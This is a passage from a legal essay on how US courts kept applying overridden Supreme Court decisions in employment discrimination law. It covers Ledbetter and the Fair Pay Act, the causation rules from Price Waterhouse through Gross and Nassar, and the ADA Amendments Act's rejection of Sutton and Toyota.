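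Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the 1991 Act had "superseded" *Lorance* and that Congress had sided with Marshall. In her view *Bazemore* governed, so each discriminatory paycheck was a new violation. She also argued that pay is unlike dismissal or promotion, since pay differences start small, build up over the years, and often stay hidden because employees do not know what their colleagues earn. She ended by saying that it was now up to Congress to act.

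Widiss identifies a weak point in Ginsburg's account of the 1991 override. Ginsburg cited a 1990 Senate committee report to show that Congress wanted to extend *Bazemore* generally, and she described the 1990 bill as materially identical to the 1991 Act. But the passage in the report explained the broader rule that Congress later dropped. The sponsors' 1991 memorandum is better evidence because it discusses the words that Congress enacted.

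### A worked example

Suppose an employer pays a woman and her male colleagues $3,000 a month each. On 1 March 2000 her supervisor gives the men a 5 per cent raise and tells her that she will get none. He does this because she is a woman, and he leaves soon afterwards. Every March from 2001 the company gives everybody the same 3 per cent raise, with no discriminatory motive, so the monthly gap grows from $150 to about $179 by 2006. In January 2006 she discovers what the men earn, and on 30 June 2006 she receives her last paycheck.

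| Whose reasoning | What starts the clock | Last day to file, 180-day limit | Last day to file, 300-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lorance* majority | The decision of 1 March 2000 | 28 August 2000 | 26 December 2000 |
| *Ledbetter* dissent | Each paycheck, the last on 30 June 2006 | 27 December 2006 | 26 April 2007 |

Under the reasoning in *Lorance*, her claim expires about five years before she knows she has one. In March 2000 she knew that she had received no raise, but she didn't know that the men had received one. Under the dissent's reasoning, she can still file after she leaves. The company may then have to explain a decision by a supervisor who left six years earlier, which was the majority's main practical concern. Oyez's summary, *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire and Rubber Company*, describes the majority's worry that workers could bring claims over pay decisions "made 20 years ago".

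### The Fair Pay Act of 2009

The House passed a bill to override *Ledbetter* about two months after the decision. Senate Republicans blocked it, but a later Congress enacted the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, which President Barack Obama signed on 29 January. This time Congress did several things it had failed to do in 1991. It included a finding in the statute that the decision was "contrary to the intent of Congress". It also applied the new rule to age and disability claims, so that courts could not keep applying *Ledbetter* under related statutes. It made the Act effective from 28 May 2007, the day before the Court ruled.

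The central provision applies "with respect to discrimination in compensation". Under it, an unlawful practice occurs when an employer adopts "a discriminatory compensation decision or other practice", when a person becomes subject to one, and when one affects her, "including each time wages, benefits, or other compensation is paid". This largely follows the 1991 amendment, with pay in place of seniority. The Act limits back pay to the two years before the charge. If it governed the example above and the woman filed on 1 September 2006, she could recover the shortfall in 22 paychecks, or roughly $3,800.

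Courts soon disagreed about what the Act's phrase "or other practice" covered. Denying an employee a promotion also lowers her future pay, and in 2009 four federal trial courts held that the Act could revive late claims about decisions of this kind. One of the cases, *Gentry v. Jackson State University*, concerned a denial of tenure, much like *Ricks*. Los Angeles Lawyer's *Determining the Reach of the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act* (2010) reported that trial courts were also applying the Act to poor evaluations and unfavourable job assignments.

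Appeals courts then held that the Act did not cover denied promotions. Harold Schuler claimed that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had passed him over for partner in 1999 and 2000 because of his age. He accepted that his claim had been too late under the old law, as Mondaq's *Appeals Court Limits the Scope of Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act* explains, but argued that the Act revived it. In *Schuler v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2010), the D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that discrimination in compensation means "paying different wages or providing different benefits" to employees in similar positions and does not include refusing a promotion. In PathLaw's *DC Circuit Restricts Scope of Lilly Ledbetter Act*, a law firm complains that the court gave "little analysis".

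The Third Circuit reached the same result later that year in *Noel v. Boeing*. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Boeing promoted Noel's co-workers over him in 2003, and he complained at the time but did not file a charge until March 2005, well after the 300-day limit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to follow *Schuler*, and cited it in *Lipscomb v. Winter* (2010) when discussing a late claim that the Navy had wrongly refused a promotion.

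### Shadow precedent or fair reading?

Fox argues that courts have read the Act too narrowly, because Congress would not have needed to add "or other practice" if the Act covered only decisions that set pay. During the Senate debate Arlen Specter, a Republican who proposed an amendment to limit the Act, said the bill "could include promotion, demotion, hiring, transfer, tenure, training, layoffs". On Fox's view, courts still follow the rule from *Ledbetter*, that a paycheck lowered by past discrimination is not a new violation, except when the discrimination was a direct decision about pay. This would make *Ledbetter* a shadow precedent. Fox proposes that the Act should still cover only some of the decisions that affect pay.

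The appeals courts can answer that "or other practice" comes after the words "with respect to discrimination in compensation", and that their reading still gives the phrase a meaning. It would cover the biased evaluations Ledbetter complained of, which lowered her pay but were not strictly pay decisions. Almost every employment decision affects pay somehow, so the broadest reading would leave very little of the 180-day limit. Ginsburg's dissent also supports the courts because, as The New York Times reported, she contrasted pay with discrete acts such as refusing a promotion. A witness made the same contrast in testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, pointing out that a discriminatory pay decision involves no clearly adverse event to alert the employee.

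The appeals courts have the better argument on denied promotions. Schuler would probably have lost even if the courts had ignored *Ledbetter* and *Lorance* and applied *Bazemore*, as the dissenters wanted. Under *Bazemore*, courts compare the pay of people in similar positions. A man who remains in his old job and earns what others in that job earn cannot show a disparity that way, however unfairly the firm chose its partners.

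The same test leads to a different result when a biased evaluation or job classification leaves a woman earning less than men who do the same work. A court that rejected her claim because there was no formal "compensation decision" would be applying *Ledbetter*'s reasoning again. Some trial courts have separated the two kinds of claim within a single case. In *Greenleaf v. DTG Operations* (2011), a federal court in Ohio refused to apply the Act to an employee's claim about not getting a managerial post, but applied it to his claim about unequal pay.

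## Causation and disparate impact: one statute amended, its relatives left alone

When Congress overrode *Ledbetter* in 2009, it amended the age and disability statutes along with Title VII. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, it had changed the rules for proving why an employer acted and for challenging neutral-looking practices that harm one group more, but it made those changes only in Title VII. Other employment statutes used similar words, so judges had to decide what the changes meant for them. For most of the next two decades, they applied the overridden decisions to those statutes. Then, in 2009, the Supreme Court decided an age case by a standard that both Congress and an earlier majority of the Court had rejected.

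### A dismissal with two reasons

Title VII forbids employers from acting against a worker "because of" her sex, race or other listed characteristic. Employers often have several reasons for a decision, and when some are lawful and others unlawful, lawyers call the dispute a mixed-motive case. An unlawful reason is a "motivating factor" if it played a part in the decision, and a "but-for cause" if the employer would have decided differently without it.

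Suppose a manager keeps a tally against each employee and dismisses anyone who reaches ten points. He gives a saleswoman seven points for missing her targets and adds five because she is a woman. Without the five points for her sex she would have kept her job, so her sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal. Her missed targets are also a but-for cause, since without them she would have had only five points. The test does not require a sole cause, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). If she had instead received eleven points for missed targets and the manager had still added five for her sex, her sex would still be a motivating factor but not a but-for cause, because he would have dismissed her anyway.

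Real managers rarely leave a tally, so a jury has to work out from testimony what the manager would have done without prejudice. Sometimes it can't tell, and the outcome then depends on which side has to prove the point. The table gives the result under the three relevant standards, assuming the woman has shown that her sex played a part.

| Standard | Without the bias she would have kept her job | She would have lost it anyway | The jury cannot tell |
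|---|---|---|---|
| *Price Waterhouse* (1989) | She wins | The employer wins | She wins |
| Title VII as amended in 1991 | She wins, with full remedies | She wins, with limited remedies | She wins, with full remedies |
| But-for cause, for the worker to prove | She wins | The employer wins | The employer wins |

Limited remedies have some value. According to the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, a court can give judgment for the worker, order the employer to stop discriminating and make it pay her legal fees, but it cannot award back pay or damages or give her the job back. The *Price Waterhouse* and but-for standards produce different results only when the jury is unsure of the facts, which is probably quite often in disputes about a manager's unspoken thoughts.

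### Price Waterhouse and its partial override

Ann Hopkins was a manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which declined to make her a partner. Some partners complained that she was harsh with staff, and some of their remarks suggested that they objected to this more because she was a woman. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), six Justices agreed that once a worker shows that her sex was a motivating or substantial factor, the employer must prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. An employer that proved this escaped liability altogether.

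The six disagreed on what the worker had to show first. Justice William Brennan, writing for four of them, required only that sex had played a motivating part. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor required direct evidence that it had been a substantial factor, and lower courts generally treated her opinion as controlling. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the three dissenters, took "because of" to mean but-for cause, which the worker would have to prove.

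Congress kept part of the decision and rejected the rest. It added a provision to Title VII under which a worker establishes discrimination by showing that her sex, race, colour, religion or national origin was "a motivating factor", even if the employer had other reasons. This test is close to Brennan's version and easier to satisfy than O'Connor's. Congress also removed the employer's complete defence, so an employer that would have made the same decision anyway has still broken the law, though it owes only limited remedies. The House committee thought the complete defence jeopardised the "fundamental" principle that people who discriminate must answer for it.

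Both changes applied only to Title VII, and neither mentioned retaliation, which the statute bans in a separate section. The House committee had noticed the difficulty, and Widiss points out that its report said courts should interpret other laws modelled on Title VII consistently with the amended Title VII. But the committee did not put this instruction in the bill, and the example in its report concerned disparate impact under the disability statute, which leaves some room to argue about how broadly the committee meant the instruction.

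### What "reading alike" meant after 1991

Courts usually read these statutes alike, but after Congress amended Title VII in 1991, that habit could support opposite answers. A judge hearing a disability case might follow the amended Title VII, or she might follow the Supreme Court's reading of the words the two statutes still shared.

The Second Circuit followed the amendment in a disability case in 2000, reasoning that nothing in the language or purpose of either statute suggested that Congress wanted different causation tests for different kinds of discrimination. In 2006 it suggested, without citing that decision, that *Price Waterhouse* governed disability claims. Courts were more consistent in age and retaliation cases, where almost all applied *Price Waterhouse*. Widiss describes the odd result that the Supreme Court's interpretation of Title VII no longer governed Title VII but still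 governed other statutes.

Judges sometimes had doubts about this choice. In *Woodson v. Scott Paper* (1997), a retaliation case, the Third Circuit observed that courts had long borrowed their rules for retaliation from discrimination law. Congress might therefore have left retaliation out of the 1991 amendment because it expected the borrowing to continue, in which case its silence favoured the employee. This was a good reason not to infer from the silence that the old rule still governed retaliation, but the court drew that inference and followed *Price Waterhouse* because the amendment's words covered only discrimination.

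### Disparate impact: Wards Cove and Smith

The Supreme Court endorsed this practice in a different area of discrimination law, called disparate impact. An employer can be liable for a practice that is neutral in form, such as a test or a height requirement, if it harms one group more and the employer has no adequate business reason for it. The worker need not prove that anybody meant to discriminate, so the motives that mattered in *Price Waterhouse* are irrelevant.

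*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned Alaskan salmon canneries, where most of the packing workers were Filipino or Alaska Native and most people in the better-paid jobs were white. The Court held that the workers had to identify the particular hiring practice that produced the imbalance. It also held that the employer only had to offer evidence of a business justification, and that the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. In 1991 Congress shifted that burden in Title VII cases, requiring employers to prove that the practice was job-related and consistent with business necessity. It made no matching change to the age discrimination statute.

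In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), police officers over 40 challenged a pay plan that gave proportionally larger raises to officers with less service, who were mostly younger. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the 1991 amendments had expanded Title VII but had not amended the age statute or addressed age discrimination. He concluded that *Wards Cove*'s interpretation of the language the two statutes share "remains applicable" to age claims. The officers lost, partly because they had challenged the plan in general without identifying the practice that caused the harm.

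The Court openly applied a shadow precedent here, but it did less damage than one might expect. *Smith* also settled that older workers could bring disparate impact claims at all, which several appeals courts had denied. Three years later, in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Court narrowed its position, explaining that *Wards Cove* governed age cases only in making disparate impact claims available and in requiring workers to identify a particular practice. The age statute has its own defence for employers who rely on reasonable factors other than age, and the Court held that an employer must prove it. So the light burden on employers, the part of *Wards Cove* that had most offended Congress, did not carry over to age claims.

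### Gross: neither the override nor the old standard

Jack Gross had worked for FBL Financial Group, an insurance company in Iowa, since 1971. In 2003, when he was 54, the company moved him from claims administration director to claims project coordinator and gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had supervised. His pay stayed the same, but he regarded the move as a demotion and sued for age discrimination. FBL said it was restructuring and that the new job suited his skills better.

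The trial judge told the jury to find for Gross if age had played a part in his demotion, unless FBL proved it would have demoted him anyway. These were essentially the *Price Waterhouse* instructions. The jury awarded him $46,945. The Eighth Circuit ordered a new trial because Gross had conceded that he had no direct evidence of bias, which O'Connor's opinion required. He asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a plaintiff claiming age discrimination needs direct evidence.

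The Supreme Court did not answer that question in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009). FBL had argued in its brief that *Price Waterhouse* should not apply to age claims at all. The federal government urged the Justices not to decide that issue, but five of them did, in FBL's favor.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with the override. The age statute has no motivating-factor provision, and Congress "neglected to add" one in 1991, though the same Act amended the age statute in other ways. When Congress amends one provision and leaves another alone, courts presume that it did so intentionally. So far this is the reasoning of *Smith*, and it implies that the override does not cover age claims.

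Thomas then reasoned that because Title VII now differed from the age statute on causation, decisions interpreting Title VII, including *Price Waterhouse*, no longer controlled the age statute. He was therefore free to interpret "because of" afresh. Dictionaries from the 1930s and 1960s define the phrase as "by reason of", and he concluded that age must be *the* reason for the decision, meaning a but-for cause. The plaintiff had to prove this, as plaintiffs ordinarily do when a statute does not say who bears the burden. Thomas added that trial judges had found it hard to explain the shifting burden to juries, so extending *Price Waterhouse* to age claims would bring no benefit.

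Stevens, dissenting for four Justices, objected that the further step did not follow. *Price Waterhouse* had interpreted the words "because of", which Congress had copied from Title VII into the age statute and never changed in either. If the 1991 amendment did not touch the age statute, that interpretation should still apply to it, just as *Wards Cove* did in *Smith*. The case for keeping *Price Waterhouse* was stronger, because Congress had accepted most of it but had flatly rejected *Wards Cove*. Stevens also pointed out that the majority's standard was the one Kennedy had proposed in dissent in 1989. Kennedy and Antonin Scalia, who had joined that dissent, were both in the majority in *Gross*.

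Thomas replied to the argument from *Smith* in a footnote. In 1991 Congress had both added the motivating-factor provision and reduced the employer's defence. He reasoned that if Title VII had already allowed motivating-factor claims, Congress would have needed only to reduce the defence. This is not convincing, because *Price Waterhouse* had produced no majority opinion and most lower courts followed O'Connor's stricter version, so Congress had a good reason to write down the version it preferred. Thomas had a better example in a 2004 decision, which held that the age statute protects older workers from discrimination in favour of younger ones but not the reverse, although Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes. Courts do sometimes read the two statutes differently. But that decision depended on what "age" means, and there is no comparable difference in what "because of"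 means in the two statutes.

None of the nine Justices wanted to apply the override to age claims. Stevens mentioned the House report in a footnote but thought the majority had "reasonably" declined to extend the amended provisions. He defended applying *Price Waterhouse*, a shadow precedent, to age cases. Widiss had criticised lower courts that same year for using it in this way, but older workers would have been better off under it than under the rule the majority adopted.

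### Why Widiss called it the hydra problem

*Practical Tips for Interpreting Statutory Overrides* (Widiss, 2015) draws on a 2012 article in which Widiss compared what happened after *Gross* to the Hydra, the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when one is cut off. Congress disliked one reading of one statute and overrode it. The Court treated the override as permission to give the same words a new meaning in a related statute, and lower courts then applied that meaning to further statutes that Congress had also left alone.

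A shadow precedent leaves a worker whom the override does not cover in the same position as before, but *Gross* left the worker in a worse one. Before 1991, an employer in an age case had to prove that it would have made the same decision regardless of the worker's age. In 1991 Congress passed a law to make discrimination easier to prove, and the Court relied on that law to remove the employer's burden. If Congress had done nothing, Title VII and the age statute would still have matched, and the Court would have had to overrule *Price Waterhouse* or find some other distinction to reach the same result.

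It might have done so. Thomas wrote that it was far from clear that the Court would adopt the same approach if the question were new, and his complaint about jury instructions applies to any statute. Perhaps five Justices would have reached the same conclusion without the override, but the override made it much easier to reach. Courts rarely overrule a reading of a statute, for reasons the opening section described, and the majority in *Gross* did not have to.

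### Retaliation, contracts and disability

The new reading soon spread. A witness told the House in 2010, in testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, that courts were already using *Gross* to weaken protections under other discrimination laws. The Court had presented its reading of "because of" as the phrase's ordinary meaning, so lower courts could hardly ignore it when they found the phrase in other statutes. *The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation* traces how courts extended the standard to other employment disputes and beyond. It also criticises Thomas for requiring age to be "the" but-for cause, which wrongly implies that a decision can have only one.

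The Supreme Court took up retaliation four years later. Naiel Nassar, a doctor at a Texas medical centre, said that a senior colleague had blocked his move to an affiliated hospital because Nassar had complained of a supervisor's bias. SCOTUSblog's *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) records a five-to-four vote, with Kennedy writing for the majority. The Court held that a worker who claims retaliation under Title VII must prove but-for cause.

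This time the amended and unamended provisions were in the same statute. Kennedy reasoned that the motivating-factor provision lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but not retaliation, and that Congress had put the provision in the section on discrimination. He also described but-for cause as the traditional rule of the common law, the law that judges develop case by case, and said that it applies unless Congress chooses something else. That extended *Gross* considerably. Thomas had drawn his conclusion from a difference between two statutes, but after *Nassar* a court could start from but-for cause in any statute and look for words that displaced it.

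According to the Federalist Society's page on the case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that earlier decisions had closely connected the bans on discrimination and retaliation. She also thought the but-for test was especially hard to apply in employment cases, because judges have to decide what would have happened if the employer had been thinking something different. The Third Circuit had raised her first point in 1997 and then set it aside. If courts routinely borrowed from discrimination law in retaliation cases, the drafters of 1991 had little reason to mention retaliation separately.

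The Supreme Court returned to causation in *Comcast Corporation v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). Entertainment Studios, owned by the African American businessman Byron Allen, sued Comcast for billions of dollars after Comcast refused to carry its television channels. The company sued under section 1981, the 1866 statute on equal rights to make contracts. The appeals court would have let the case proceed if race had played some part in Comcast's refusal. The Justices unanimously required but-for cause, as Amy Howe reported for SCOTUSblog, and Justice Neil Gorsuch saw "no evidence of an exception" to the usual rule in the statute's text or history.

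Chemerinsky, in *A Major Step Backwards for Civil Rights*, predicts that *Comcast* will affect how courts read many other federal statutes, though he admits that, having lost the case 9–0, he may not be the best person to tell the story. The vote matters because Ginsburg and Breyer, who had dissented in both *Gross* and *Nassar*, agreed with the result in *Comcast*. Section 1981 was not copied from Title VII and does not contain the words "because of". It compares a person's rights with those of white citizens, which naturally leads a court to ask what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white. Gorsuch also reused the argument from *Gross*, relying on Congress having amended section 1981 in 1991 without adding a motivating-factor test, but he could have reached the same result without it. *Comcast* is therefore weaker evidence of a hydra than *Nassar*. Still, it contrasts oddly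 with *CBOCS*, in which the Court took the 1991 amendment of the same statute as a reason to allow retaliation claims that Congress had not mentioned.

Most of the appeals courts that have decided the question also require but-for cause in disability claims. *Lewis v. Humboldt Acquisition Corp.* (2012) involved a nurse who sometimes used a wheelchair and whose employer said it had dismissed her for an outburst at work. The Sixth Circuit had until then required disability to be the *sole* cause, a test it had borrowed from an older disability statute. The full court replaced that test with but-for cause from *Gross*, so in that circuit *Gross* helped employees. The Fourth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits have also adopted but-for cause.

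Employees had a better textual argument in these cases than Gross had. The disability statute of 1990 adopts Title VII's remedies by reference, and since 1991 those have included limited remedies for a worker whose employer would have made the same decision anyway. The courts answered that the limited remedies apply only to violations of Title VII's motivating-factor provision, which the disability statute does not contain. That is a possible reading of the cross-reference, although it leaves part of what Congress adopted without effect.

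### One worker, several standards

The Supreme Court has not ruled on the standard for disability claims. Federal employees' age claims rest on a differently worded provision. In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), the Court held that the government violates that provision if age plays any part in how it reaches a decision, but that an employee must prove but-for cause to get her job back or receive damages. *Gross* still governs private employees' age claims. State law can differ from federal law. Texas bans discrimination by race, sex, age and disability in a single sentence and applies the motivating-factor test to all of them, so Widiss advises courts there to analyse age and disability claims separately under state and federal law.

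*Cross Statute Employment Discrimination Claims and the Need for a Super Statute* (2022) describes a hypothetical man who says his employer regarded him as a "crazy, old Russian". He would have to sue under three federal statutes. He could win on national origin by showing that it was a motivating factor, but he would have to prove but-for cause on age and, in most places, on disability. Stevens had warned in *Gross* that the decision would complicate every case with both age and Title VII claims.

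The but-for test may even defeat these claims. In the tally example, if the man's record were spotless but the manager gave him five points for each of the three prejudices, he would have fifteen points and lose his job. Removing any one prejudice would leave ten points, which is still enough to dismiss him. No single prejudice is therefore a but-for cause, although an unprejudiced manager would have kept him. Strictly applied, the test defeats the age and disability claims. A judge would probably balk at a defence that relied on the employer's other two prejudices, but she would have to find a reason outside the test to reject it.

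### Was the silence of 1991 a choice?

The Court's presumption is defensible. Congress amended both Title VII and the age statute in the Act of 1991, and a provision limited to Title VII may have been all that a majority would accept. If courts carried each amendment over to similar statutes, employers would face new liabilities under laws that Congress had not voted to change.

The Court treated Congress's failure to amend other laws as an affirmative "choice". In *Communication Breakdown*, Widiss replies that this conjecture ignores the conditions under which Congress legislates. To satisfy the Court in *Gross* and *Nassar*, the drafters of 1991 would have had to find every provision with similar wording and guess how a later court might interpret each. Kennedy's own dissent in *Price Waterhouse* had assumed that the new framework for Title VII would extend to age claims. A drafter who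 read all the opinions in 1991 would have found no suggestion that the two statutes might be treated differently.

The other changes to the age statute do not show much either. One of them dealt with the time limit for going to court, and a legislator can change a filing deadline without considering whether the words "because of" a few sections earlier should also be changed.

The presumption also supports less than the Court concluded from it. If Congress deliberately left causation in age cases alone in 1991, it left *Price Waterhouse* in place, because every appeals court to consider the question applied that decision to age claims. That would justify the result in *Smith* and the dissent in *Gross*, but it doesn't show that Congress preferred but-for cause. The majority could answer that the Supreme Court had never applied *Price Waterhouse* to age claims, so Congress had no settled reading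 to leave in place. That is accurate, but it makes the but-for standard depend on the dictionaries and on the ordinary rule that plaintiffs prove their claims. Both were available in 1989, when six Justices interpreted the same two words in Title VII and rejected that standard.

Members of Congress introduced the Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act within months of *Gross* to restore the motivating-factor test. The House passed versions of it in January 2020 and June 2021, but the Senate passed neither. It is hard to see why the Senate's inaction should count as congressional approval of *Gross* when the House voted twice to override it.

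The drafters of those versions had learned from 1991, when Congress changed the causation rule in one statute and left related statutes alone. They proposed amending the age statute, the disability statute of 1990, the older disability statute for federal agencies and their contractors, and the retaliation section of Title VII, but not section 1981. If Congress enacted that text, a court following *Gross* could reason that Congress had considered causation across the whole field and had deliberately left section 1981, and every other statute missing from the list, under the but-for rule.

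## Disability: two decisions rejected by name and still cited

Courts that kept using *Gilbert*, *Lorance* or *Price Waterhouse* could usually point to something Congress had left out of its amendment. The ADA Amendments Act of 2008 left far fewer such gaps. It rejects two Supreme Court decisions by name, lists the propositions in them that Congress thought wrong, and changes a related statute to match. Some courts still applied the two decisions to disputes that the Act plainly governs.

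### What Sutton and Toyota required

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects only people with a disability, so a dismissed employee has to show that she has one before a court considers her employer's reasons. She can do this by showing that she has an impairment that "substantially limits one or more major life activities", that she has a record of such an impairment, or that her employer regarded her as having one.

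In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), twin sisters sued after United rejected them as pilots for failing its standard for uncorrected vision. Their eyesight was 20/200 or worse without glasses and normal with them. The Supreme Court held that neither sister had a disability, because a court must take into account the benefit of any "mitigating measure", such as glasses or medicine, when it judges an impairment. On the same day it applied this rule to a mechanic who took medication for high blood pressure and to a driver with sight in one eye whose brain had learned to compensate. The three federal agencies responsible for the ADA had all taken the opposite view.

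The sisters also argued that United had regarded them as disabled. The Court answered that an employee making this claim must prove that the employer mistakenly believed she had an impairment that substantially limited a major life activity. She therefore needed evidence of how severe the employer thought the impairment was, not just evidence that the employer had acted because of it.

*Toyota Motor Manufacturing v. Williams* (2002) concerned a car plant worker with carpal tunnel syndrome. The Court held that courts must interpret the definition of disability strictly, "to create a demanding standard for qualifying as disabled". An impairment had to be permanent or long term and had to prevent or severely restrict activities "of central importance to most people's daily lives".

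Suppose a forklift driver has epilepsy. Without medication he would have several major seizures a month, but with it he has a mild one about twice a year. His manager learns of the diagnosis and dismisses him, saying he doesn't want an epileptic in the warehouse. Under *Sutton*, the court considers the driver as he is on medication. Under *Toyota*, two mild seizures a year do not severely restrict his daily life, so he has no disability. He would also struggle to prove that the manager regarded him as disabled, because the manager may have disliked the condition while knowing that the seizures were rare. The driver loses before the court considers whether the dismissal was fair. In *Todd v. Academy Corp.* (1999), a federal court in Texas decided a similar case this way against an employee whose medication left him with occasional "light seizures".

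*Explaining "Not Disabled" Cases Ten Years After the ADAAA* (Porter, 2019) lists diabetes, cancer, multiple sclerosis, bipolar disorder and cerebral palsy among the conditions that courts found not to be disabilities. One court decided that cancer had not substantially limited a man, although he had died of it before the decision.

### What Congress rejected

According to Feldblum, Barry and Benfer, in *The ADA Amendments Act of 2008*, the ADA's supporters had expected in 1990 that the older Rehabilitation Act and the ADA's legislative history would clearly instruct courts to read the definition of disability broadly. The Senate passed the amending Act by unanimous consent and the House by 402 votes to 17, and it took effect on 1 January 2009.

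Congress wrote in the statute itself that *Sutton* and *Toyota* had narrowed the protection it intended, and it "rejected" specific parts of each. It also endorsed the reasoning of a 1987 Supreme Court decision on "regarded as" claims in place of *Sutton*'s. Congress rarely explains an override so fully. According to the *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, guidance from the EEOC, which enforces the employment provisions, Congress also disapproved of the EEOC's 1991 regulation defining "substantially limits" as "significantly restricts".

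Congress then changed the provisions that courts apply.

| Question | *Sutton* and *Toyota* | The ADA since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the court count the benefit of medication and other aids? | Yes | No, except for ordinary glasses and contact lenses |
| How should courts read the definition? | Strictly | In favour of broad coverage |
| What counts as a major life activity? | Activities central to most people's daily lives, and perhaps not working | A long list that includes working, and major bodily functions such as those of the brain |
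| What must an employee show in a "regarded as" claim? | That the employer believed the impairment substantially limited her | That the employer acted because of an actual or perceived impairment, unless it was transitory and minor |

The forklift driver would now get past the first stage. The court has to ignore the benefits of his medication, and the Act covers episodic conditions like his. Under the EEOC's regulations, epilepsy will "virtually always" qualify. He could also bring a "regarded as" claim, since the manager dismissed him because of his epilepsy. He would still have to prove that this was the reason, usually under the but-for test, and that he could do the job safely.

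### What Congress left alone

Congress kept the basic definition of disability, including the requirement of a substantial limitation, which Porter notes an earlier bill would have dropped. Courts can therefore still cite *Sutton* for the rule that they must assess each person individually, and *Toyota* for the rule that an impairment alone is not enough. But the Court in *Sutton* had used individual assessment as one reason for counting mitigating measures, a conclusion judges can no longer rely on.

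The *Sutton* sisters would probably still fail to show that their eyesight substantially limited them, because of the exception for ordinary glasses. Congress addressed their situation separately by barring employers from testing uncorrected vision unless the test is job-related and necessary. It clearly rejected the reasoning in *Sutton* but kept part of the result. This differs from the override of *Gilbert*, which clearly changed the result but left judges arguing about the reasoning.

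In *Still Kickin' After All These Years* (2015), Widiss sorts later citations of the two decisions. Some are plainly proper, such as when a court cites a part that Congress did not touch, applies the old law to events before 2009, or describes the old test to explain how it has changed.

Others are arguable, and they raise the same questions about reasoning and related statutes as the earlier overrides. Pennsylvania did not amend its disability law after 2008, and several federal trial courts have concluded that the old standard still governs it. In one 2014 case, a plaintiff had adequately alleged a disability under federal law but not under Pennsylvania law, though courts had previously read the two the same way. But the Iowa Supreme Court decided that year that it could read Iowa's unamended statute consistently with the amended ADA. The Eleventh Circuit followed *Sutton* in a housing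 case because the Fair Housing Act resembles the pre-amendment ADA.

Courts also disagree about short-term impairments. The Act excludes "transitory and minor" impairments from "regarded as" claims and defines transitory as lasting six months or less, but it sets no minimum duration for an actual disability. The EEOC concludes that an impairment lasting less than six months can qualify if it is serious enough. This reading helps employees by relying on Congress's silence, the kind of argument that defeated older workers in *Gross*. Some courts have accepted it, including one in a case about kidney stones that required surgery and two weeks' recovery. Others have kept the traditional view that temporary conditions do not count. Widiss thinks they are wrong but concedes that their view does not clearly contradict the text.

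### Courts that never mentioned the Act

Widiss was mainly looking for citations with no such excuse. She used Shepard's, the Lexis service that tracks how courts cite earlier decisions, to find opinions from 2013 to 2015 that cited *Sutton* or *Toyota*, and then read many of them to look for patterns. She did not read disability cases that cited neither decision, and she does not claim that her examples are typical.

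She was "rather shocked" by how many opinions applied the old tests to events after 2008 without mentioning the Act. In *Pleasant v. D&N Electric* (2013), a federal judge in Georgia relied on *Sutton*'s rule about mitigating measures, although both sides had lawyers. In *Shaughnessy v. Xerox* (2015), six years after the Act took effect, a judge in New York still required a permanent or long-term impairment that severely restricted activities central to daily life.

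Many of these cases were about discrimination by public bodies, which a separate part of the ADA covers, and several arose under the Rehabilitation Act. The new definition applies to the whole ADA, and Congress amended the Rehabilitation Act to adopt it, so neither was a gap like those Congress had left in 1991. Widiss suggests that lawyers outside employment law may have heard less about the change. Congress can avoid the inference that the Court drew in *Gross* by amending every relevant statute, but judges and lawyers still have to learn about the amendments.

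Courts that used the wrong test may still have reached the right result. Widiss expects that many of the employers would have won anyway, either because the employee had no disability even under the broader definition or because the employer had a lawful reason for acting.

### Courts that mentioned it and applied the old test

Other judges knew about the Act and still applied the law it had replaced. In *De La Noval v. Papa's Dodge* (2015), a man who had sprained his back at work said that for several months the pain had kept him from lying down to sleep. The judge in Connecticut mentioned the Act, then relied on older decisions to hold that this was not a disability. In *Morris v. Town of Islip* (2014), the plaintiff could not raise his right arm above his head, and his doctor had forbidden him to lift more than 15 pounds. The court followed older rulings that similar lifting restrictions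 did not amount to a disability, without asking whether those rulings had depended on *Toyota*'s strict standard.

Judges made this kind of mistake most often in "regarded as" claims. In *Morgan v. Goodwill* (2013), for example, a federal trial judge in Colorado quoted the new provision, under which it does not matter whether the employer thought the impairment was limiting. He then set out the *Sutton* test, which depends on what the employer thought, as the one that applied "[i]n the Tenth Circuit", apparently without noticing the contradiction.

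After quoting *Sutton*, he added that a statute had superseded it "on other grounds". Lawyers use this phrase when a later law has overridden a different part of a decision from the one they are quoting, but Congress had overridden the part he quoted.

An employee can lose a good claim because of this mistake. In a 2014 Tennessee case against UPS, separate from Peggy Young's, a man also named Young had hit his head at work, and his doctor restricted his lifting, driving and bending. The court called it "settled law" that he must prove his employer had wrongly thought him unable to do the job. It then held UPS's compliance with his doctor's restrictions against him. Under the amended ADA, the court should have asked whether UPS had acted against him because of his injury.

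### How the mistake spreads

Opinions in these cases usually set out the legal test before applying it, and judges often take that passage from an earlier opinion in the same circuit, which can lead to mistakes. In *Baker v. Windsor Republic Doors* (2011), the Sixth Circuit correctly applied *Sutton*'s test for "regarded as" claims, because the events happened before 2009. But it too wrote that a statute had abrogated *Sutton* "on other grounds". In *Wingfield v. Escallate* (2014), a trial court in Ohio cited *Baker* as authority that the Sixth Circuit had "retained" the old test, even though the dispute before it arose after the Act took effect.

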